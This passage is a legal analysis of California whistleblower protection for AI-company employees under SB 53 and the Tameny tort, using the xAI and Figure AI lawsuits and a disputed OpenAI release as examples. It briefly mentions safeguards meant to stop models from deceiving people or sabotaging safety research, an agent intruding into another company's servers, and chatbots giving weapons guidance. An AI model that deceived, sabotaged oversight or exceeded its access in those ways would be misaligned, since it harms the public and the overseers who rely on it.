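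The second ground is new in California. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so it did not protect an employee who warned of a danger that broke no law. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can give that warning to a manager, to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to the Attorney General or to a federal authority. The section does not cover social media posts or interviews with journalists. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

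Large developers must also let covered employees report these matters anonymously inside the company. LawAI points out that employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel as the Act intends and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who wrote the report and fires them.

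Section 1107.1 gives a covered employee some advantages that the tort does not. A judge can order the company to pay the employee's lawyer and can issue an injunction while the case is pending. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

Lawyers disagree about which damages the statute allows. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, states that covered employees can seek damages for any harm. Luskin objects that the section does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and she expects lawsuits over what it allows. If she is right, a Tameny claim matters even to an employee whom the statute clearly protects. The tort would also help someone who refused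 to take part in a violation, because section 1107.1 covers only disclosures.

### Is the policy fundamental?

SB 53 easily meets the first two requirements of the Stevenson test because it is a statute and addresses danger to the public. Whether its policy was well established depends on the date of the firing. An employee fired in the summer of 2026 can cite an Act that had been in force for months, though the company may argue that it is too new. The Act came too late for Devin Kim, who is suing over an earlier firing.

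The legislature's findings help show that the policy is fundamental. In them, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes, and described whistleblower protection as a "key" means of making the industry more transparent. Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Three states is far fewer than the 45 with age discrimination laws in Joan Stevenson's case, but a law about a new technology cannot have a long record.

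A judge could well hold that SB 53's duties to report incidents and to avoid false statements about catastrophic risk support a wrongful discharge claim. Companies must report incidents so that the authorities can respond to threats to public safety, and a false statement about catastrophic risk could leave the authorities unprepared. Jennifer Scott won her preschool case on staffing ratios, although breaching them exposed the school only to a fine. A company could answer that SB 53 is about paperwork, since its penalties are civil and its findings also mention balancing risks against benefits. That is a fair description of some provisions. For example, the transparency report must list the languages a model supports, and firing an engineer for complaining that the list omitted one would hardly offend a fundamental policy.

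It would be harder to draw a general duty of safety from the Act. In one finding, the legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. An employee's lawyer would quote this, but the legislature did not make due care a duty or penalize carelessness. The finding resembles the broad statement of purpose that Justice Baxter thought too general to enforce through employment lawsuits.

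### Do the Act's own remedies exclude the tort?

If a fired employee bases a Tameny claim on section 1107.1, the employer may argue that the section already provides a remedy and that the employee must use it. Under an old rule, when a statute creates a new right and provides a remedy for its breach, the injured person may use only that remedy. In *Strauss v. A. L. Randall Co* (1983), the California Court of Appeal applied the rule to age discrimination. The common law had not forbidden such discrimination, so an employee whose right came from the statute was "confined to the statutory remedy if one is provided". The right to report an AI danger that breaks no law also comes from statute rather than the common law.

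The California Supreme Court treated discrimination law differently in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990), in which two assistants sued their employer for sex discrimination. The court held that the state's employment discrimination statute, which contained a savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws), did not displace other state laws, "including claims under the common law", and that sex discrimination could support a wrongful discharge claim. In *Stevenson v. Superior Court*, the majority later allowed a similar claim for age discrimination. A dissenting opinion objected that such suits duplicate the statute's remedies and let employees avoid the procedures the legislature designed.

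A statute's own remedies sometimes prevent it from serving as a policy source. Section 132a of the Labor Code protects workers who claim compensation for injuries at work, and only a special board can hear complaints under it. Glick cites *Dutra v. Mercy Medical Center* (2012), in which the Court of Appeal refused to let an employee base a Tameny claim on that section because the claim would have given her broader remedies and procedures than the legislature had provided.

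That ruling has limits. In *City of Moorpark v. Superior Court (Dillon)* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that section 132a did not stop a disabled worker from suing under other laws. So even if section 1107.1 could not supply the policy for a tort claim, an employee could still base one on the hacking statutes or another law.

SB 53 gives employees a good answer to the whole argument. A claim under section 1107.1 goes to an ordinary court, not a special board. The section's remedies are cumulative to those under "all other laws of this state", and under a separate clause the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Luskin thinks it is unclear whether this language includes the common law, but she believes AI employees can still bring the public policy tort. *Rojo* supports her view because the court counted common-law claims among the state's laws.

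The company could argue that these clauses preserve only claims employees already had, and that before 2026 nobody in California could sue for being fired over a warning about a lawful danger. The employee has the stronger argument. The tort has existed since 1980, courts have always applied it to policies that legislatures enacted later, and the words "all other laws" are not limited to old claims. A company with a large award at stake would still have strong reason to appeal.

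### The evaluator and the product engineer

Suppose a biologist at a large frontier developer tests whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The results suggest that it could, and that it supplies steps the biologist cannot find in any published source. The biologist tells the head of safety that someone could use the model to kill thousands of people in one attack. The company has followed its framework and told no lies. It fires the biologist a week later.

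Under the general laws, the biologist would probably lose because the company was not knowingly helping anyone build a weapon. Section 1107.1 changes the result. The biologist is a covered employee because assessing this kind of risk is the biologist's job. The warning concerns expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the feared attack would be a single incident causing far more deaths than the threshold of 50.

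The company would probably argue that the danger was not "specific and substantial", since no attacker had used the model, or that the model's answers were already available elsewhere. The biologist does not have to disprove either argument, and needs only to have had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. LawAI worries that even this standard will deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate. The biologist would be much safer with a report that explains which steps the model supplied and how they could lead to an attack than with one that just calls the model frightening.

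The biologist would not have this protection at an outside testing firm. The Act does not cover contractors or organizations that evaluate models for developers, even if they run the same test and get the same result.

Suppose a product engineer who designs the chat window reads the biologist's results and sends the same warning to their own manager. The danger is the same, but the engineer is not responsible for assessing or managing it, so section 1107.1 does not apply. Section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer either, because they have no violation to report.

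The engineer's lawyer could argue in tort that a warning benefits the public equally no matter who gives it. The rulings for George Collier and Richard Green offer some support, because both came before section 1102.5 protected internal complaints like theirs. But Collier had reported suspected crimes, and Green could rely on a federal regulation. The engineer's only source of public policy would be a Labor Code section that protects other employees.

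*Jennings v. Marralle*, a 1994 age discrimination case against a small business, weakens the engineer's claim because the California Supreme Court refused to extend the tort beyond the statute. The comparison is not exact, because the legislature had exempted that employer altogether, while an AI developer already owes the duty to its safety staff.

Still, the legislature plainly considered employees outside the covered group. Section 1107.1 preserves their right under section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53, but does not mention reports of dangers that break no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who was eligible for protection. The limit therefore looks deliberate, and a court would probably enforce it.

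The engineer's actual work matters more than the job title. Someone assigned to build the filter that blocks questions about viruses is arguably "addressing" the risk. An engineer with no such task could still report a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company had publicly claimed that the model gave no useful help with biological weapons and the test results showed otherwise. Every employee can make such a report under section 1102.5, and a Tameny claim could then rest on the same rule.

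### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An engineer who thinks the company is ignoring its published framework is in a better position. The first public accusation of this kind came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

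OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests.

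Critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The allegation therefore remains disputed and unproven.

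Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told a manager on the day before the release, "We're shipping this without the safeguards our framework requires," and OpenAI had fired the engineer for it. There is no public evidence that this happened. The engineer would not need to be a covered employee, because section 1102.5 protects everyone who reports a breach of SB 53. The engineer would need only a reasonable suspicion of a breach, not proof that OpenAI had misread its framework. OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous would make it difficult to call the engineer's reading unreasonable.

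If the engineer had objected by refusing to help with the release, section 1102.5 would require a judge to decide whether the release actually broke the law, so OpenAI's reading of the framework could defeat that part of the claim. The engineer would also have weaker grounds for suspicion if, by the time of the objection, they knew that the autonomy tests had come out negative and that managers read the framework the way OpenAI later did.

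Companies can avoid many such disputes by changing the framework first, which the Act allows if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law mostly requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". An engineer who objects that a properly amended framework is now too weak is again disagreeing with a lawful decision.

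### Could federal law override SB 53?

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no statute preempting it, and the main attempts had come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. An employee fired today can therefore still rely on SB 53.

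Congress could change this. A House draft bill released in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

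The House's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but preserve generally applicable laws. Those subjects overlap heavily with the duties in SB 53. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast expects the issue to move to a Democratic-controlled House in January.

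If the FRONTIER Act passed in its narrower form, the Tameny claim should survive, because it applies to employers in every industry. An employee might lose SB 53 as a source of public policy, but could cite any federal duties that replaced it, since the California Supreme Court accepts federal law as such a source. Whether section 1107.1 would survive is harder to predict. It applies only to AI developers, so it is not a general law, but protecting a whistleblower is not obviously the same as regulating transparency or incident reports.

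The nuclear industry provides a useful precedent in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Vera English worked for 12 years as a laboratory technician at a General Electric plant in North Carolina that made nuclear fuel. She lost her job in 1984 after she complained about safety, and she sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In the U.S. Supreme Court, the company argued that federal law barred her claim because federal control of nuclear safety left states no power to regulate it, and because Congress had already given nuclear whistleblowers a federal remedy.

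The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for English. It accepted that the federal government occupied the whole field of nuclear safety but held that her claim lay outside it, partly because the state tort law she relied on was not motivated by safety concerns. It also held that the federal whistleblower remedy did not displace the state claim. This helped her in practice because state tort law could provide punitive damages and the federal law did not, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Whistle-Blowers Still Can Sue, Justices Rule*. Even the federal government had supported her, arguing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out suits over retaliation.

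*English* suggests that courts will not lightly assume that a federal AI safety law abolishes state claims by fired employees. But the case would not help an employee if Congress expressly abolished those claims. Unlike English's claim, a Tameny claim based on SB 53 also depends on a state safety policy, and the legislature wrote section 1107.1 to protect the public from AI. A researcher who reported both a breach of the framework and an unlawful intrusion into another company's computers should therefore plead the hacking statutes as well, because a federal ban on state AI rules would leave those in place.

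## How do the suits by Devin Kim and Robert Gruendel identify a public policy?

Two engineers, Devin Kim and Robert Gruendel, lost their jobs in September 2025, just before Newsom signed SB 53, so they have had to identify a public policy from a source other than SB 53. Kim worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk co-founded. Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a startup that builds humanoid robots. Each says his employer fired him for warning that its product was dangerous, and each is suing for wrongful discharge as well as under the Labor Code. Neither has proved his account in court, so the events described here are allegations.

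### Kim's warnings about Grok

Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court on June 9, 2026 (*Kim v. X.AI Corp.*, No. 26CV495445). His version of events comes from the *Complaint* (2026), written by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and built its platform for collecting training data. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to Kim, Ba called AI safety "useless" and wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible because "AI will kill us all anyway".

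Kim describes these warnings:

| Date | What he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few people and resources for safety, after xAI released Grok's image generator | Ba; Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs and biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| Summer 2025 | Grok was biased and treated racial groups differently | Ba |
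| July 2025 | The weapons risk again; he proposed stronger biological tests and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination by the model | The legal department and others; Ba received a copy |
| September 12, 2025 | A progress report on the safety project | Musk |

At least once, Kim tried to raise the possibility that Grok would help someone develop anthrax, and Ba indicated that this was not a concern. On July 8, 2025, Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full time that month. He gathered data on catastrophic risks and continued a study of Grok's biases that he had started with Hendrycks.

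The two men planned to demonstrate their work in the week of September 15. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the firing had no basis. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason.

Some of the most striking allegations do little to establish a public policy. Kim says Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. But a chief executive's instructions are internal policy, like the rules James Turner accused his brewery of breaking. Kim also says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. He does not say that he objected at the time, and foreign law is a doubtful source of public policy anyway. His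 lawyers also point out that Grok later generated sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. This may show that xAI's safeguards were poor, but it happened in the months after Kim was fired.

### Section 1102.5 as the policy source

For the wrongful discharge count, Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code and section 11549.63 of the Government Code as statements of public policy. Kim also sues directly under the two Labor Code sections.

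Using section 1102.5 this way is reasonable. The legislature protects employees who report suspected violations because their reports benefit the public, and an employer who fires one of them discourages others from reporting. In Aaron Killgore's case about the Army helicopters, the Ninth Circuit let a statutory claim and a tort claim over the same reports go to trial together. The section also easily meets most of the Stevenson test because it is old enough and serves the public.

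This law protects only reports about violations of some other law. An employee who cites it must still identify that other law, so the tethering requirement is as strict as before. The only advantage for the employee is a lighter burden of proof, because a reasonable suspicion of a violation is enough. Kim's claim therefore depends on whether his warnings gave reasonable cause to suspect that xAI was breaking a law or was about to.

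Employers can raise another objection if the employee reported a violation of a minor law. Suppose a company fires an engineer for reporting that a form went to a state agency a day late. Section 1102.5 may protect the report, but the company would argue that filing forms on time is not a fundamental policy. The engineer would reply that the fundamental policy is the protection of whistleblowers, whatever they report. The company's argument seems better, since otherwise firing an employee for reporting any statutory violation would be a tort. This objection is weaker against Kim because the laws he cites deal with weapons, deception and discrimination.

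Section 98.6 forbids employers to punish employees for exercising their rights under the Labor Code. Kim's lawyers rely on it because it also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so it gives him no separate policy. It may still help with proof. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on Gruendel's suit, explains that the section presumes retaliation when a firing comes within 90 days of the protected activity. Kim was fired three days after his meeting with Musk. The presumption can be rebutted by the employer, and it doesn't show that a complaint was protected.

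Under section 98.6, Kim's lawyers also mention his "refusal to participate in violations", but he describes no such refusal. Killgore lost on this point, and Kim can expect to lose on it too if he presses it.

### Which law did Kim think xAI was breaking?

Kim's lawyers cite section 842(p), the federal law against teaching people to make weapons, as the public policy behind the warnings about bombs and biological weapons. They write that Grok would give information to users who xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. The statute requires actual knowledge, so "reason to know" is not enough. Kim also does not mention any particular user.

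Kim could answer that he is an engineer and that a reasonable mistake about the law does not defeat a claim based on a report. That is true, but the conduct he suspected must still match the offence, as Linda Ferrick's case showed. xAI would add that Kim's July proposals were suggestions for a better product. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions is sensible advice, but a company can usually reject it.

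The laws against deceiving customers are more promising because they are old statutes with clear prohibitions, and Kim would not have to show that building Grok was illegal. Kim's lawyers cite the Unfair Competition Law and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which forbids businesses from claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks. They say Kim believed xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate.

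Kim describes telling his managers about problems with Grok but not about problems with xAI's advertising, and his lawyers quote no advertisement. Richard Green did not have to name a law either, but his complaint described the conduct itself, shipping defective aircraft parts. Kim's claim would be much stronger if he could point to a specific promise about Grok's safety or neutrality and show that the people he warned knew xAI was making it. His written report to the legal department may be his best evidence, because company lawyers are more likely than engineers to connect a product's faults with what the company tells its customers.

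The argument about his warnings of racial bias has a similar gap. California has strong laws against discrimination, but the lawyers cite only section 11549.63 here. They do not mention the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which prohibits businesses in the state from discriminating against customers because of race. Unlike section 11549.63, that act prohibits specific conduct, though it is unclear whether a chatbot's biased answers would violate it.

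### Findings that command nothing

On its face, section 11549.63 seems to state the kind of public policy an AI safety researcher needs for this claim. Subdivision (c) declares that the speed of generative AI "necessitates proactive guardrails" against risks that include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and discrimination. It also declares that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design, development, deployment or use of AI systems. Kim warned about biological weapons and discrimination, and says he wanted guardrails.

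The section comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), called the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. The section opens with "The Legislature finds and declares", and all eight of its subdivisions are findings, statements of intent or recommendations. The act's duties are all in its last two sections and apply only to the state government. The Department of Technology must keep a report on generative AI up to date. The Office of Emergency Services must analyse threats to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. State agencies that use AI to communicate with people about government services must tell them so.

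Newsom (2024), in *SB 896 Signing Message*, described the act in the same way, as writing into law parts of his 2023 executive order on the use of AI within state government. He said the Office of Emergency Services was already working with frontier AI companies on risks to the energy system, and he told the office to examine water and communications next. He did not mention any duty for the companies.

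Kim still has a respectable argument. Under the Stevenson test, a statute must set out the policy but need not impose a penalty or a duty. The legislature wrote these words, so a judge who relies on them is not inventing policy, and few policies could be more fundamental than preventing bioterrorism. The findings also extend beyond the state's own software. Subdivision (e), which Kim's lawyers do not quote, expresses the legislature's intent that "all GenAI systems" minimise bias and comply with the laws on privacy and civil liberties.

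The argument against him is stronger. Subdivision (c) states that guardrails should be built, but not who should build them, what kind or by when. Elsewhere in the same act, the legislature wrote specific, binding requirements. A state agency that uses a chatbot to discuss public benefits must display a disclaimer throughout the conversation, and if the chatbot speaks aloud, it must give the disclaimer at the start and again at the end. The act has no comparable requirement on bioterrorism. In subdivision (h), the California Legislature suggested that agencies consider making rules on the risks of generative AI, which implies that it expected any binding rules to come later.

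James Carter's case supports the same conclusion. In a passage quoted by Seyfarth Shaw, the court wrote that a ban on the football coach's advice to students had to be "enacted explicitly by the Legislature, not implicitly by the courts". Carter could at least cite a section that told school staff when they could help a pupil with medicine. Section 11549.63 contains no instruction to private companies, so a court could not easily say that xAI violated it. Justice Baxter's objection to broad statements of purpose is stronger here than it was in the aviation case.

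So the section probably cannot support Kim's claim on its own, but it could help alongside another law. If he shows he reported that xAI made false statements to customers about Grok's safety, and the company answers that exaggerated marketing is trivial, he can cite the findings as evidence that the legislature takes these dangers seriously.

### Two weeks too early

SB 53 would have been a much better source of public policy for part of Kim's case, but Newsom signed it two weeks after Ba fired Kim on September 15, 2025. A Tameny claim cannot rest on a policy that did not exist at the time of the firing.

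Suppose Ba had fired Kim on January 15, 2026, and everything else had happened as Kim describes. Kim was working full time on safety and collecting data on risks such as biological weapons, so he was probably a covered employee. LawAI counted xAI as a frontier developer that month. Section 1107.1 would have protected a warning to Ba, his supervisor, about a specific and substantial danger of mass death, even if xAI was breaking no law and Kim had not found a user who was planning an attack.

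Under the new law, Kim would still have needed reasonable cause to think the danger was specific and substantial. His December 2024 complaint about resources would not meet that standard, although test results showing what Grok would tell someone about anthrax might. His reports about racial bias would also have had little protection, since the law deals with catastrophic risk.

Kim's lawyers do not cite SB 53. They could argue that it only spelled out a policy California already had, using the 2024 findings as proof. xAI would answer that the legislature gave employees a new right to warn about dangers that break no law because they had no such right before. That answer is hard to refute, at least for the weapons warnings.

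### Gruendel's robots

Robert Gruendel complained about a danger in his own workplace. He sued Figure in federal court in the Northern District of California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had more than 20 years of experience in robot safety when he started at Figure in October 2024. He says that in his first week he found the company had no formal safety procedures for its robots and no system for reporting incidents. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in making computer chips.

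In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. By his account, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day Figure gave him a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact".

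Gruendel then wrote to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He says Adcock ignored the message, so he told the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, to get staff away from the robots immediately. A malfunctioning robot had punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blogger's account of the complaint, adds that another robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel pressed for a certified emergency stop, but Figure allegedly dropped the certification work. The company also removed a different safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

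Figure fired Gruendel on September 2, 2025, and he says the reason it gave was a "change in business direction". Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that, according to his lawyers, the firing came only days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints". After he sued, a company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had "terminated" him "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. A jury would have to consider that explanation if the case reached trial, but it does not affect whether his complaints involved a public policy.

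### Staff, investors and households

Gruendel's suit relies on the same Labor Code sections as Kim's, 1102.5 and 98.6, and on the tort. DDG describe the public policy behind his tort claim as workplace safety and the prevention of serious physical harm. California's courts accepted this policy long ago. The employee in *Hentzel*, the smoking case, relied on section 6310 of the Labor Code. Seyfarth also cite *Franklin v. The Monadnock Co.* (2007), which relied on employers' duty to provide a safe workplace and encourage reports of credible threats of violence. An employer has the same duty to protect its staff from a robot that punches at random as from a violent colleague.

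Figure will have trouble arguing that no law covered these complaints. It could instead argue that Gruendel exaggerated the danger, perhaps citing a June 30 LinkedIn post in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach". But the post was about the robot's battery and predated the impact tests. A good-faith belief that the workplace is unsafe is enough for section 6310, and Gruendel had measured the impact force himself.

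Gruendel's complaint about investors is less certain to qualify. Figure allegedly showed investors a detailed safety plan during a funding round and scaled it back once the round closed. Gruendel warned company leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". State and federal law forbid companies to deceive people who buy their shares, and unlike the embezzlement that Daniel Foley reported, the deception would have harmed people outside the company. Gruendel also told the managers what kind of legal problem he saw, which is more than Kim appears to have done about xAI's statements to consumers. But a company may honestly present a plan and later change its mind. Gruendel would need a reason to suspect that Figure's executives already intended to weaken the plan when they showed it to investors, or that they kept describing it to investors after dropping it.

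Gruendel also feared for future customers. At the start of 2025 Adcock asked him what it would take to put the robots in people's homes, and Gruendel drew up a second safety plan. He says Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. Workplace safety law does not protect a family that buys a robot. Section 387 of the Penal Code, on concealed dangers, might protect them, since a household robot is much more likely than a chatbot to fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But the section requires a "substantial probability" of serious harm, which is hard to show for a robot that the company may still redesign before selling it to households.

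### Why the smaller danger makes the better claim

Gruendel has a much stronger claim than Kim because a law already required Figure to keep its employees safe from the hazards he complained about. This is so even though thousands of people could die if Kim is right about Grok, while the most dramatic incident in Gruendel's case damaged a refrigerator.

The suits also differ in who was in danger. Gruendel could name colleagues who stood next to the robots every day, and Figure owed them a duty as their employer. The harm in Kim's suit is a biological attack, which Grok could cause only if a stranger got useful help from it, made the weapon and released it. That crime may never happen, whereas an unsafe workplace can be illegal before anyone gets hurt.

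The evidence also differs. Gruendel can compare the force of a blow with the force that breaks a skull, and jurors can understand the result without training. Biologists would have to judge whether Grok's guidance on anthrax is "usable," and they may disagree about how much a novice could do with it. That makes it easier for xAI to present the dispute as one about how cautious a company should be, though it does not make Kim's fear unreasonable.

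If Gruendel had complained only that a robot might one day injure a child in someone's home, his case would look more like Kim's. SB 53 might also not have helped him, even if Figure had fired him after the act took effect. Figure was not on LawAI's list of known frontier developers, and a single skull fracture caused by a robot is far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

### Where the suits stand

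As of early December 2026, no ruling, answer, motion to dismiss or demand for arbitration is publicly known in either suit. Some may have gone unreported, since news outlets rarely follow an employment case after the first week. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, or 60 if it waives formal service. Gruendel sued more than a year ago, so Figure has probably responded in some way, unless the parties have settled.

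Either court could rule early on whether the suit identifies a public policy if xAI files a demurrer or Figure files the federal equivalent, a motion to dismiss. Kim's claim is more vulnerable at that stage. If the judge finds his policy sources too vague, his lawyers could ask to amend the complaint, ideally to add the specific statements about Grok that he believed were false.

The two courts may also treat the same question differently, because the federal judge in Gruendel's case must generally follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in favour of Killgore and the judge in Santa Clara County does not have to.

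Either dispute could go to arbitration instead of court. Many employment agreements require arbitration, and Kim had a written agreement with xAI, although his lawyers do not mention an arbitration clause. An arbitrator could still award damages for wrongful discharge, but the decision would usually be private and would not bind a court that later had to decide whether section 11549.63 expresses a fundamental public policy.

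## What if the employer says it fired the employee for something else?

An employee who reported an obvious crime still loses a Tameny claim if the jury believes the company fired them for something else, such as missing deadlines or leaking documents. Figure says it fired Robert Gruendel for poor performance, and Devin Kim says xAI's reason for firing him kept changing. Safety researchers are easy to accuse of leaking because they handle secret information and often discuss it with outside experts. OpenAI made a similar accusation when it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.

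### A substantial motivating reason

The employee must show that the protected report or refusal was a substantial motivating reason for the firing. This wording comes from the California Supreme Court's *Harris v. Santa Monica* (2013), a discrimination case. Wynona Harris was a probationary driver for the city's bus service. She had two minor accidents and twice failed to warn her supervisor in time that she would miss the start of a shift. In May 2005 she told him she was pregnant, and he replied, "Wow. Well, what are you going to do?" Four days later he received a list of probationary drivers who were not meeting the city's standards, including Harris, and she lost her job that week. The judge told the jury that her pregnancy needed only to be "a motivating factor" in the firing, and the jury awarded her $177,905.

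The court considered three tests. The strictest would have required Harris to prove that the city would have kept her if she had not been pregnant. The loosest, which she preferred, would have let her win if the pregnancy played any part. The court chose the one in between, which required her to prove that the pregnancy was a substantial reason for the firing, though not necessarily the only or main one. It rejected the loosest test because it did not want employers to pay for "mere thoughts or passing statements" unrelated to the decision.

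An employee can lose a verdict because the jury's instructions left out one word. Romeo Mendoza, a nurse with more than 20 years at a hospital, reported that a supervisor was sexually harassing him. The supervisor claimed that Mendoza had consented, and the hospital fired them both. Mendoza brought a Tameny claim, and the jury awarded him $238,328 by nine votes to three. In *Mendoza v. Western Medical Center Santa Ana*, Justice Ikola (2014) ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked jurors whether the report was "a motivating reason" for firing him, rather than "a substantial motivating reason".

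A manager's joke about "doomers" is weak evidence for a fired AI researcher if the manager made it at a party, but much stronger if it appears in the email approving the firing.

### When the company had two reasons

Many employers have both a lawful and an unlawful reason for firing someone. Under *Harris*, a company that had an unlawful reason can still avoid paying damages if it proves that, more likely than not, its lawful reason alone would have led it to make the same decision at the time. The court thought that an employee who would have lost the job anyway should not receive a windfall. But the lawful reason must actually have motivated the company when it decided, so a reason its lawyers discover later does not count for this defence.

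Harris had sued under California's employment discrimination statute, so she could still ask for her lawyer's fees and an order against further discrimination. An employee who sues only in tort may get nothing. In *Davis v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2016), the jury found that William Davis's age was a substantial motivating reason for his termination, but also that Farmers would have terminated him anyway for legitimate business reasons. The California Court of Appeal applied *Harris* to his Tameny claim and denied him damages and fees.

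The claims in Davis and Mendoza were both based on policies in the discrimination statute, and the courts reasoned that the tort should follow the standard of the statute behind it. By that reasoning, a Tameny claim based on section 1102.5 might require employers to meet that law's heavier burden of clear and convincing evidence.

Suppose a tester reports that an AI agent is inside another company's servers, and copies training code to a personal laptop the same week. The company fires the tester. If the jury decides that the company would have fired anyone for copying the code, the tester recovers nothing in tort, even if the managers were furious about the report. If the company had only warned other employees who copied code, the jury might well reject that defence.

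### How employees prove pretext

Companies rarely write down an unlawful motive, so most employees rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts often use a three-step test before trial. The employee first presents facts that suggest retaliation, the company then gives a lawful reason for the firing, and the employee must then offer evidence that this reason is a pretext. The employee has the burden of persuasion throughout.

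Timing is usually the easiest evidence to find. Ikola thought a jury could infer retaliation partly because the hospital had fired an excellent nurse soon after he complained. But in *Arteaga v. Brink's, Inc.* (2008), the California Court of Appeal held that timing alone does not show that an employer's stated reason is false. Otherwise, an employee who expected to be fired could gain protection by complaining the day before.

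Changing explanations can also show pretext if they conflict. The Ninth Circuit held in *Washington v. Garrett* (1993) that a jury may distrust an employer that gives fundamentally different reasons for the same decision. In *Nidds v. Schindler Elevator Corp.* (1996), it drew no such inference from two compatible reasons. A jury could therefore infer pretext if a company first blamed a researcher's poor work and later blamed a leak, but probably not if the company first mentioned "a breach of trust" and later explained that it meant a leak.

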